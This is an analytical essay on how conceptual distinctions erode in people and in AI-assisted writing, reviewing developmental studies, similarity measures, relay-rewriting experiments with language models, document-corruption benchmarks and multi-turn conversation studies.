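In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) describe how a merged concept should show up across several tasks. A person with such a concept should never apply its parts separately in a systematic way, should sometimes mix them when explaining the same thing, and should have no beliefs about how they relate. If a concept is missing altogether, no task should reveal even part of it.

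The researchers gave 78 children aged three to nine a series of tasks about size, weight and density. They asked which cubes would fit in a box, to test size, and which would make a foam bridge collapse and squash a toy alligator, to test weight. Some cubes were large but light, and others were small but heavy. Children who had merged size and weight should have made more mistakes on these cubes, but almost none did so consistently. Even the three-year-olds distinguished size from weight.

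Density was harder. The children first learned to put steel objects in a "steel family" and aluminium objects in an "aluminium family". They then sorted ten new pieces covered in yellow paper, so that they had to judge by size and weight. The critical pieces were two small steel ones and two large, heavier aluminium ones. A child who sorted by weight alone would put some or all of these in the wrong family. The researchers scored each child's whole pattern of answers, because a single mistake could have many causes. In two other tasks, the children compared pairs of objects and said which was steel or which was made of "a heavier kind of stuff".

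| Age | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Weight and density mixed | Density separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

These counts combine the results of all three density tasks. Smith and colleagues conclude that children at first have no concept of density, then include it in their concept of weight, and finally separate the two. The first step is the least certain, because the scoring placed half of the youngest children in the mixed group. The study also compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time.

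The study is better evidence about how to diagnose a merged concept than about how an adult loses a distinction, because the children had not yet learned to separate weight from density, whereas the manager separated accuracy from calibration in the first few minutes. Still, it shows several ways a test can mislead.

Some mistakes had causes other than merged concepts. When children compared the weights of two cylinders, 89% of their errors were judgments that the weights were equal, mostly because they could not feel the difference. In the bridge task, many mistakes came from placing the boundary between heavy and light at a different point. A manager who misreads a chart, or who sets a stricter standard for "accurate", could also give answers that make it look as if they had lost a distinction.

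Children with mixed patterns also did better on a critical piece if they had recently handled one of similar size but different material. The last such piece came on average 1.8 items before their correct answers and 3.1 items before their wrong ones. Task order may also have mattered, since eight children with a mixed concept let density influence their judgments of weight, and seven of them had done a density task earlier in the same session. A test given soon after somebody mentions calibration could therefore make the manager's grasp of it look firmer than it is.

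In a later classroom task, TERC's *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material*, children compare same-sized cylinders of brass, aluminium and a hard plastic to feel which material is heaviest. They then see different amounts of the same materials and answer questions about how heavy the materials are. A child who has not separated an object's weight from the heaviness of its material will let the object's weight interfere with the answers. The design ensures that everyone has the relevant facts before the test begins, which would also help to separate the manager's false beliefs from a merged concept.

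### Rival accounts of what changes

Carey and her colleagues treat a concept as part of something like a theory. The children they studied came to separate density from weight as their ideas about matter changed. Most four- to six-year-olds said that a polystyrene ball weighed nothing, while most eight- and nine-year-olds said that everything has to weigh something. On this view, researchers should look at how people use related concepts to explain and predict things, because testing one word is not enough.

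In *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, Chi distinguishes revising a belief, transforming a mental model, and moving a concept from one broad category to another, such as from objects to processes. A student who thinks of heat as a kind of stuff has to recategorize it as a process, and correcting individual facts may not be enough. For the insurance office, this suggests asking what kind of thing the manager thinks a confidence score is. Someone who treats "99%" as a reading from an instrument will use it differently from someone who treats it as a claim that the system might get wrong. A test of accuracy and calibration as two properties of a system could miss a shift from one view to the other.

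Andrea diSessa's approach, often called "knowledge in pieces", treats knowledge as a collection of nearly independent elements rather than as a theory. diSessa and Sherin (1998), in *What changes in Conceptual Change*, start from a version of Carey's model and argue against it. *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories* describes the dispute between these two views and says that research has historically favoured the theory view, but discusses arguments for the alternative. In diSessa's *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, a high-school class works out a correct account of how objects reach the same temperature, building it from intuitive ideas that earlier research had documented.

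In one study, a high-school class works out a correct account of how objects reach the same temperature, building it from intuitive ideas that earlier research had documented.

Smith and colleagues take the children's mixed answers as a sign of one concept with two parts. But if knowledge comes in pieces, people will give mixed answers whenever different situations bring different pieces to mind, and there may be no single concept behind them. A test should then vary the situation and record the answers given in each.

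The second reading seems more plausible for a session of a few hours. The changes Carey describes take years, and an adult is unlikely to rebuild their understanding of statistics in an afternoon. The manager has more likely stopped thinking of calibration when discussing staff checks, and one reminder might bring it back. That would make the loss easier to repair, but the review rule would be just as bad without the reminder.

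### Instruments and their scores

In *card sorting*, people put cards into groups, and researchers compare the groups at two points in time. In the earlier example, the manager first sorts eight systems into four pairs and later into two groups of four. Of the 28 possible pairs of systems, eight that were apart are now together, so the two sorts agree on 20 pairs, or 71%. The merger shows clearly in this figure. But if people can choose their own basis for sorting, the manager might just have switched to sorting by price. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by naming the two families in advance.

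In a *similarity judgment*, a person decides which of two things is more like a third. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them one animal or US politician. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice, and the two answers matched 88% of the time.

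Researchers can use that figure to estimate how much change to expect by chance. If 12% of answers differ on a second attempt, someone whose concept has not changed will still change about four of 36 answers. Nine or more changes would occur about 2% of the time if every question were equally prone to change. But the 88% comes from repeats within one sitting, so answers given hours apart may vary more.

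Researchers often use multidimensional scaling to turn similarity judgments into a map on which similar items lie close together. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) mentions its use in tracking how children's understanding of numbers develops. If a manager comparing AI systems began treating accuracy and calibration as the same thing, systems that differed only in calibration would move closer together on the map. The same would happen if the manager still saw the difference but no longer cared about it.

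*Pathfinder networks* treat ratings of how closely terms are related as distances. Two terms keep a direct link unless every step of some indirect route between them is shorter than that link. Researchers can compare two networks by dividing the number of links the networks share by the number that appear in either. The table uses invented distances, where 1 means very closely related.

| Manager's ratings | Accuracy to "reliable" | Calibration to "reliable" | Accuracy to calibration | Links kept | Overlap with early network |
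|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 3 | 6 | Accuracy–reliable, calibration–reliable | – |
| Late, concepts merged | 2 | 2 | 2 | All three | 0.67 |
| Late, "reliable" means accurate | 1 | 7 | 6 | Accuracy–reliable, accuracy–calibration | 0.33 |

In the last row, the manager has changed only the meaning of "reliable" and still separates accuracy from calibration, yet the overlap score shows a larger change than it does for the merger. The distance between accuracy and calibration is more useful here because it falls from 6 to 2 in the merger and otherwise stays the same. Even that distance is ambiguous, since people may rate two terms as closely related just because they have been discussing them together.

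In a *concept map*, a person writes down terms and joins them with labelled arrows, such as "accuracy → does not guarantee → calibration". An argument map shows how claims support a conclusion, whereas a concept map shows how someone relates concepts. Scorers usually count the valid statements or compare the map with an expert's. The statement "high accuracy → means → trustworthy confidence scores" would be strong evidence of a problem. But a manager who left calibration off the map might lose only a point or two, and scorers could not tell whether the manager had forgotten it or thought it unimportant. As with sense labels, two people should score each map independently.

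A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test in which the wrong answers match common misunderstandings. The best-known example, the Force Concept Inventory, covers basic mechanics. Researchers often report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Suppose the manager gets 16 of 20 questions right before a session, then learns the answers to two more but starts missing two that depend on calibration. The score stays at 80% and the gain is 0, so the total doesn't show the loss. An inventory would reveal that the manager had merged accuracy and calibration only if it included questions that distinguish the two and researchers reported those answers separately.

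### Hidden differences in what words mean

Marti and colleagues used their similarity data to estimate how many versions of each concept people have. They grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that allowed for the 12% of answers that changed on a second attempt. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether words such as "graceful" applied to the same animals and politicians, and the estimates were similar. For example, most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

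Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they had. Across most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed about two-thirds. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most of them thought they were in the majority. Asking the manager and a colleague whether they mean the same thing by "reliable" would therefore be a weak test of whether they do.

People answering an ordinary survey question can also draw the boundaries of a concept differently and have no reason to notice. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, describe earlier research on the question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" About half of the respondents counted only puffs they had inhaled, and the rest counted all puffs. Some counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% would count one after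 a single puff.

Duan and Lupyan's experiments suggest that part of the variation comes from general habits. Some people judged animals mainly by biological category, while others gave more weight to things like habitat. People who favoured categories for animals also tended to do so for manufactured objects, although the correlation was only 0.33. Comparing a person's answers with their own earlier ones, rather than with somebody else's, should remove much of this variation, because a stable habit will affect both sets.

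The researchers then tested whether such differences matter for communication. One group of participants wrote three one-word clues for each of 20 target words, and another group tried to guess the targets. Pairs with more similar habits did slightly better, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be close to zero. Unlike people in a conversation, the guessers couldn't ask questions.

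Differences over abstract words are probably harder to resolve. People who disagree about a penguin's colour can look at a penguin, as Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* points out, but they can't look at fairness or freedom. "Reliable" is also fairly abstract, but the manager can at least check a test record.

Two people can hold different concepts from the start and keep them unchanged for years, so this variation is not in itself erosion. But it means a researcher needs to know what each participant meant at the beginning, and can't assume they began with the dictionary definition.

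### Conceptual pacts

People who talk together repeatedly often shorten their descriptions. Someone may begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and soon say only "the dinosaur". In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called these temporary agreements on how to describe something *conceptual pacts*. Each pact belongs to a particular pair of speakers and depends on what they have already said to each other.

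*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* tested whether AI agents form them. It compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents in a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other finds it among 20. Human pairs needed an average of 3.9 turns per correct guess in the first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session. The agents needed about two throughout. Late in their sessions, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%.

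Players who describe the same shape will share some words even if they have never met. To account for this, the researchers built artificial pairs by combining rounds from different sessions in which players described the same shape at a similar stage. Real human pairs shared far more wording than artificial ones. Among the agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. The agents' similar wording therefore came mostly from the task and their training, and they succeeded without forming pacts.

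The result has limits. GPT-5 is older than the leading models of late 2026, nothing in the game rewarded short descriptions, and no person played with an agent. The agents' sessions were also shorter, because a session ended if an agent revealed a shape's hidden label. Agents mentioned each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, so they had less opportunity to develop a shorter name.

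A pact and an eroded term can look identical in a transcript, because in both a short expression replaces a longer one. They differ in whether the speakers can still pick out the same cases. "The dinosaur" leaves out the colour, but both players can still find the right shape. If a second, green dinosaur appeared, they would probably go back to saying "the orange dinosaur". The manager and the assistant never go back to "accurate but badly calibrated", even when they have to decide which answers to check, so "reliable" is not a harmless pact.

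A pact can also fail when someone outside the conversation reads the agreed word. A board member who reads "the system is reliable" was not there when the speakers agreed on "reliable" and cannot tell what the word left out.

Long descriptions also carry a risk. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review experiments in which people heard instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally take "tall" as a hint that there is also a short cup, and look at the tall one sooner. They stopped doing so when the speaker often added unnecessary descriptions and called things by the wrong names. If an assistant qualifies nearly everything, users might similarly stop treating "on routine questions" as a sign that unusual questions are different. The qualifier would then remain in the transcript but no longer affect what the user thinks. None of these experiments involved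 an AI assistant, so this is only a possibility to test.

### Testing people before and after a session

None of the experiments above tested people's concepts before and after a long session with an AI assistant. A study that did could give participants a set of cases at the start, let them work for several hours, and then give them a matching set with the same contrasts in different wording. As with a concept inventory, it should report separately the answers that depend on each distinction.

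The early test may remind participants that calibration matters, much as the density tasks seem to have affected the children's later judgments of weight. Researchers could check for this by giving the early test to a random half of the participants. If that half kept the distinction more often, the test probably helped them keep it.

People also forget things without AI, so a comparison group should work on the same problem for the same length of time, either alone or with another person. If both groups lost the calibration distinction equally often, the cause would more likely be the length of the task than the assistant. The final test should have two parts, because participants may still know a distinction but not think of it. They would first make a decision that depends on the distinction, with no hint that it matters, and then judge cases that make the contrast obvious. Someone who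 fails the first part and passes the second still has the concept but didn't use it to make the decision.

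## Experiments on repeated rewriting by AI

Lost distinctions are easier to detect in texts than in people. When a model rewrites a document many times, researchers can keep the original and check every later version against it. To detect the same loss in a person, they have to test that person twice, and the first test can affect the second.

Rewriting can damage a text in several ways. An *omission* leaves something out. A *changed stance* keeps the topic but changes how strongly the text supports a claim, or who is making it. An *outright error* adds something that the original contradicts or doesn't support. Omissions and changed stances are close to erosion, because the new version may contain nothing false. Errors matter less here, since a fact-checker with access to the original can find them.

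### One hundred relays of a news article

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash with a version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the last version with the first. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and told the model to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier steps, then received only the resulting message and the same instruction. They ran 100 of these chains, each 100 steps long.

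Beforehand, they had listed 26 details in the article, including names, dates, the cost, the council's vote, two quotations and two hedges (qualifiers that express uncertainty, such as "likely"). After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 details remained, or 34%. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 relays, and the count then settled at about nine. Asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader barely changed the count, because by then the model had no access to the missing details.

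| Kind of detail | Share surviving 100 relays | Relays until half the chains had lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Place, organization, money, quantities | 50% to 100% | More than 100 |
| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | Below 25% | 1 to 3 |

A single relay removed hedges from about half of the chains, giving them a half-life of one step. The result is therefore relevant to ordinary chat software, which may summarize the early part of a long conversation only once or twice. But the experiment used one model and one relay instruction, which invited the model to leave things out. An instruction to keep every qualification might have produced very different results.

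Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the loss of hedges as "certainty inflation", in which tentative claims become firm ones. The counts alone don't establish this, because claims disappeared as quickly as hedges did. If a hedge disappears together with the claim it qualified, the text becomes shorter but no more certain. To measure lost qualifiers, a researcher would have to count the chains in which a claim survived without its hedge.

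One of the relayed versions, which the researchers later showed to human readers, contains several kinds of damage in three short paragraphs:

| Original article | Relayed version | Kind of damage |
|---|---|---|
| The project will create an estimated 35 jobs. | No mention of jobs | Omission |
| 62% of residents support it, 27% oppose it and 11% are undecided. | 62% view it favourably. | Omission |
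| A councilman who voted against it argued that the timeline was unrealistic. | Schedule delays are highly probable. | Changed stance: an opponent's argument is now the article's own assessment |
| A parks project in 2019 went 40% over budget. | This project could go up to 40% over budget. | Error: the figure belongs to another project |
| Construction will begin in January. | The project starts in January 2024. | Error: the original gives no year for the start |

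The councilman's argument is the closest of these to erosion. The original separates what the city announced from what one critic predicted, and the relayed version loses that distinction. To judge how likely the delays were, a reader would need to know that the prediction came from someone who had voted against the project.

Whether a point survived also depended on the text around it. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. When the environmental argument was relayed alone, 34% of its key phrases survived, compared with only 14% when it shared a text with three other arguments. On average, arguments that the researchers had classified as strong survived better in shared texts than weak ones. The manager's remark about calibration might likewise survive in a summary of a short conversation but not in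 one that also covers dates, costs and staff training.

### What a list of details can measure

Checking each copy against a list of details annotated in the original shows which kinds of information the text has lost, and at which step. This method is good at finding omissions. FActScore checks the claims in the copy instead, so a copy that said only "Riverside will spend $4.7 million on its libraries" would get a perfect factuality score, although it contains just two of the 26 details. A researcher who wants to separate omissions from errors therefore needs both checks.

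Overall similarity is a different measure from either check. After 100 relays, about two-thirds of the details and three-quarters of the words had gone, but the embedding of the message still had a similarity of about 0.78 to that of the original article. This score isn't the percentage of content that survived. Embeddings respond strongly to a text's topic, and the last message was still about the Riverside libraries. Anyone monitoring a conversation with embeddings alone could easily conclude, wrongly, that a summary had kept what mattered.

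Counting details has its own weaknesses. A program that searched the relayed article for "40%" would count the detail as preserved, although the number now describes a different project. A simple count also gives "Tuesday" the same weight as the warning that the budget was likely to increase, even though losing the warning is much worse for a decision about the budget.

Suppose someone makes such a list for the insurance conversation and includes the 90 correct answers and the 99% stated confidence as two items. A later summary might say, "The system scored 90% for accuracy and 99% for confidence." Both figures are still there, but a board member could take them for two good marks. The list also needs an item for the relation between them, such as "its confidence is higher than its accuracy justifies". Without that item, the count would not show that the summary had lost the distinction the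 manager wanted to preserve.

Somebody should write the list of details in advance, as with the test cases for measuring a merger. Someone who writes it afterwards may choose details because they are missing, which would exaggerate the loss.

### Certainty moves towards the middle

Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the connection speculative, and the most assertive called weight loss "a biological certainty". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 relays, each text averaged close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

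The relays therefore removed most of the differences in certainty between texts, rather than simply making everything sound more certain. That is a loss if readers use those differences to judge the evidence. A manager who had marked one finding as a guess and another as well established might get back a summary that stated both with the same moderate confidence.

A certainty score can miss a change in what a text claims. One cautious original said that any connection between sweeteners and weight was "merely hypothetical" and that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The relayed version cited "recent research" for the view that sweeteners may help less than people hope, and added that people typically make up the saved calories later in the day. The original mentioned no recent research of this kind and left the effect open. The change is partly one of stance and partly an error,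 although the relayed version's level of confidence looks reasonable.

Two categories merged most clearly in a test with social media posts about a new job, each written to express one emotion. After 100 relays, a language model acting as judge still labelled 89% of the joyful posts as joy and 9% as hope. It labelled only 32% of the hopeful posts as hope and the other 68% as joy, so the difference between looking forward to something good and celebrating it had largely disappeared.

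The conditional entropy used earlier for the insurance systems can measure this loss. Suppose that half of the posts began as hope and half as joy, so that identifying a post's original emotion takes 1 bit. Before the relays, the judge's labels identified the emotion every time, leaving no uncertainty. Afterwards, someone who knew only the new label would still lack about 0.93 bits. This result is weak evidence about technical terms, because the posts were exaggerated and the judge was a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers could still apply the measure to rewriting experiments if the originals fall into known categories.

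The final rewrite for a human reader sometimes changed the posts more than all the relays before it. After 100 relays, the judge still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious. One more rewrite, with an instruction to share the message with a human reader, reduced this to 27%. Most of the posts that changed category now expressed hope. Experiments where models write only for each other may therefore miss changes that appear when a model addresses a person.

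### What readers noticed

For each topic, about 200 people read either the original texts or relayed versions that the model had rewritten for human readers. On four factual questions about the library article, readers of the original averaged 81% correct, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most of that difference came from missing information rather than poor memory. The relayed article left out the number of jobs and the councilman's name, and almost nobody got those two questions right. On the two facts it did contain, readers scored 78% and 88%.

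Readers partly noticed the loss. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the article gave them enough information, they rated the relayed version 2.86 and the original 3.49. They also noticed when general words replaced an argument. A long text on whether universities should host controversial speakers shrank to two sentences about a "four-pillar framework", which listed free expression, educational value, safety and reputation but left out the reasoning behind each. Readers' ratings of how fairly the text presented both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46.

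By contrast, ratings for both the cautious and the assertive sweetener texts rose after relaying. Readers found the relayed cautious text more credible than the original (4.42 against 3.78) and its confidence more appropriate (4.74 against 3.72), even though it cited research that the original didn't mention. The originals were deliberately extreme, so readers may have had good reason to prefer calmer wording. But they couldn't see that the claim had changed, and the smoother text gave them no reason to look for the original.

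### When a model edits a person's writing

When a model relays a message, it has to select what to leave out. Editing seems safer because the writer has already decided what to say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied both writing with a model and editing by one.

In the writing experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those used it heavily. A model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than among people without access. Compared with people without access, heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

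Although assignment was random, the participants chose how much to use the model, which weakens the comparison. People without a strong opinion may have been more likely to let it write for them. A neutral essay can also contain more distinctions than a one-sided one. The result is evidence of a possible change in stance, but it doesn't show that the writers had lost a distinction.

For the editing experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The students' revisions are a useful baseline because people also change their meaning when they revise. The researchers used embeddings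 to measure the changes, and found that the students made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, making the essays less personal.

A shift in embeddings can come from style as well as meaning, so individual edits are better evidence of changes in meaning. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. It also dropped "perhaps" and changed the student's stance by adding that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

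It is less clear how often this happens when someone asks only for grammar corrections. In the main comparison, the models also received the expert's comments, which could concern claims, evidence and reasoning, and so gave them a reason to change the content. On one embedding measure, the average shift without the comments was 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.033 and 0.042 with them. Grammar requests alone therefore had a much smaller effect on this measure, although removing only the word "perhaps" can change a claim and would barely change the embedding. The results for "minimal" edits also need caution, because the prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

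Instructions also mattered in an earlier study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Small models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Prompts that gave the models less freedom to depart from the text reduced the distortion, as did controlling the *temperature*, which sets how randomly they choose each word, but neither prevented it completely.

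That study mostly measured outright error. In one chain through Thai, a story began with a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell and wrecked a passing car. It ended with a small car receiving compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Anyone who compared the two versions would see the problem at once. The advice about prompts could still help with subtler losses. For instance, a prompt could tell a model to keep every hedge and named source in a summary, but these experiments did not test that instruction.

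### Damage over twenty edits

In longer projects, a person may ask a model to make a series of different changes to the same document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced a test of this called DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. It uses pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

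The researchers wrote a program for each field to compare the two versions. The recipe program accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but lowers the score if 200 g becomes 800 g. After ten pairs of edits, or 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT 5.4 71.5. These three, the study's frontier models, lost about 25% on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. The percentages are losses in a similarity score, not the share of sentences that became false. Newer models may do much better, since GPT-4o, released much earlier than GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7.

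The average scores fell smoothly, but the scores of individual documents did not. For the three frontier models, more than 80% of the loss came from pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points. Between these drops, the models often reproduced a document almost perfectly. Conversations could follow the same pattern. If many sessions each lose a distinction in a single turn, but at different times, their average will appear to decline gradually. Researchers therefore need to examine individual sessions before concluding that a loss was gradual.

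Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from altered content by counting items such as ingredients or ledger entries:

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Coverage is the number of items in the new version divided by the number in the original, up to a maximum of 1. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and a score of 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.15. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. Most of the damage by these stronger models was altered content, so the headline figure is weaker evidence about omissions, and counting items would miss much of the damage.

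The study tested embeddings and language-model judges on a larger scale, and both tended to score damaged documents too highly. When the original and the new version were of similar length, GPT 5.4's ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the specialized scores, and one embedding model's at about 0.40. The gap between similarity and preserved detail therefore extends beyond the one news article in the library experiment. Conversations, unlike recipes, have no standard format that a program could parse, so a list of details written by hand may be the closest substitute for that kind of parsing.

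In a smaller test with four models, rotating through different edits left scores roughly 20 points lower than repeating the same pair of edits ten times. Ghafouri and Ferrara repeated one instruction throughout, which may help explain why their chains stabilized. In a long session, a person asks for explanations, tables, drafts and summaries, and each request gives the model a different reason to rephrase the same point.

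### When a person can reply

In these rewriting chains, nobody can object between steps, and each model sees only the latest message. In a conversation, if an assistant summarizes the test as "the system was reliable", the manager can restore the distinction by answering, "Accurate, yes, but its confidence was far too high." The model can also still read the original statement, unless the software has dropped or summarized the early turns.

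A person can also make the loss worse. If the manager accepts the summary and uses "reliable" in the next request, the model has two recent examples of the coarser word to follow. A relay chain has no such approval, so it could lose precision faster or slower than a conversation does.

The requests also differ, because a model told to pass on the important parts is allowed to omit the rest, whereas the manager never asked the assistant to stop separating accuracy from calibration. The person who wrote a text may also still remember a detail that the text has lost.

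Laban and colleagues expect more damage if users give their instructions over several turns, because models perform worse when they receive a task in pieces. Their test did not include such exchanges or let users correct mistakes. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest an experiment closer to these exchanges, in which people and models take turns in a chain, to test whether the human steps restore the variety that the models remove or speed up its loss.

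## Controlled experiments on long conversations

Researchers usually study long conversations by having a program play the user, so that they can run the same conversation many times. Most of these studies measure whether the model's answers are right, and some measure its opinions or style. These results are only indirect evidence about erosion, because a model can make arithmetic errors without losing any conceptual distinctions, and vice versa.

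### Tasks that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want a little at a time. To measure how this affects models' performance, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into short pieces. One instruction is to calculate how long a boy needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tested model could answer at any turn, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the user had no pieces left.

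The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task. When an instruction was split across several messages, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when the models received it all at once. A score of 80 would therefore become about 49. The paper's introduction gives a smaller fall, from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of 28%. To check whether splitting had removed information from the instructions, the researchers also sent all the pieces together as a list. The models then kept 95% of their original scores, so lost information explains little of the drop.

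Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and calculated two figures for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well a model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. A model that scores 60 every time has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, while one that scores 100 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the other four has the same average, but an aptitude and an unreliability of 100. When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same task then differed by about 50 points. The gap was still about 30 points when the researchers removed as much randomness as they could from the model and the simulated user.

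Many failures began when a model answered after seeing only part of the instruction, guessed the rest, and then relied on that guess in later turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces, so length was not the main cause.

Erosion may vary just as much between runs. If the insurance manager had the same conversation ten times, the assistant might bring up calibration again in six of them. One transcript is therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant loses a distinction.

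### Forgetting or misunderstanding

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a reply by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), attributes the problem to misread intentions. A model trained to be helpful will give a provisional answer to an incomplete request by guessing what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a detail without rejecting the guess, the model may assume the user accepts it.

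Liu and colleagues added a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the first model to answer. Another model derived the mediator's rules from earlier failures and successes. These rules include taking facts only from the user and ignoring the assistant's guesses. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task.

| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
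|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with whole instructions, but the four scores behind it average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the lost points. Other memory aids for GPT-4o-mini helped much less. A summary of the conversation raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory program that retrieves earlier facts raised it to 56.5. The model already had the facts but seems to have lacked a clear statement of how they fitted together.

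Parts of Liu and colleagues' argument are less convincing. They say that users leave out information no model could recover, but in this benchmark the user has revealed everything by the end of a failed conversation, and models do well when given the same pieces in a single list. They also say that all models suffer a relative loss of about 60%, but models in the earlier study kept about 60% of their scores, so the loss was nearer 40%. The mediator's success also resembles a result that Laban and Hayashi had already reported, in which GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. Restating everything in one place recovers much of the lost performance, whether the cause is unreliability or misunderstanding.

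In the insurance conversation, the manager's early remark about calibration may still be in the context window when the assistant drafts the review rule. Retrieving the remark might not be enough. Somebody also has to point out that it affects which answers staff should check.

Newer models have the same weakness, though perhaps to a smaller degree. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, scoring them from 0 to 1. Splitting the instructions lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.14 and Grok 4.5 by 0.16, compared with 0.19 to 0.22 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. The strongest models of late 2026, which do not include Luna or Grok 4.5, may do better still. But Grok scored highest with complete instructions and still lost more than Luna when they were split, so a model's skill with single requests is an imperfect guide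 to how it handles a conversation.

### How a model's own replies constrain it

Huang and colleagues found that errors stopped carrying over in real chats when they replaced a model's earlier replies with filler. Li and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. They replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model regenerate its final answer.

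Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, but the effect varied by task. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to other software and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The gain did not come from shortening the text, since in a subset of 264 conversations it was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original reply.

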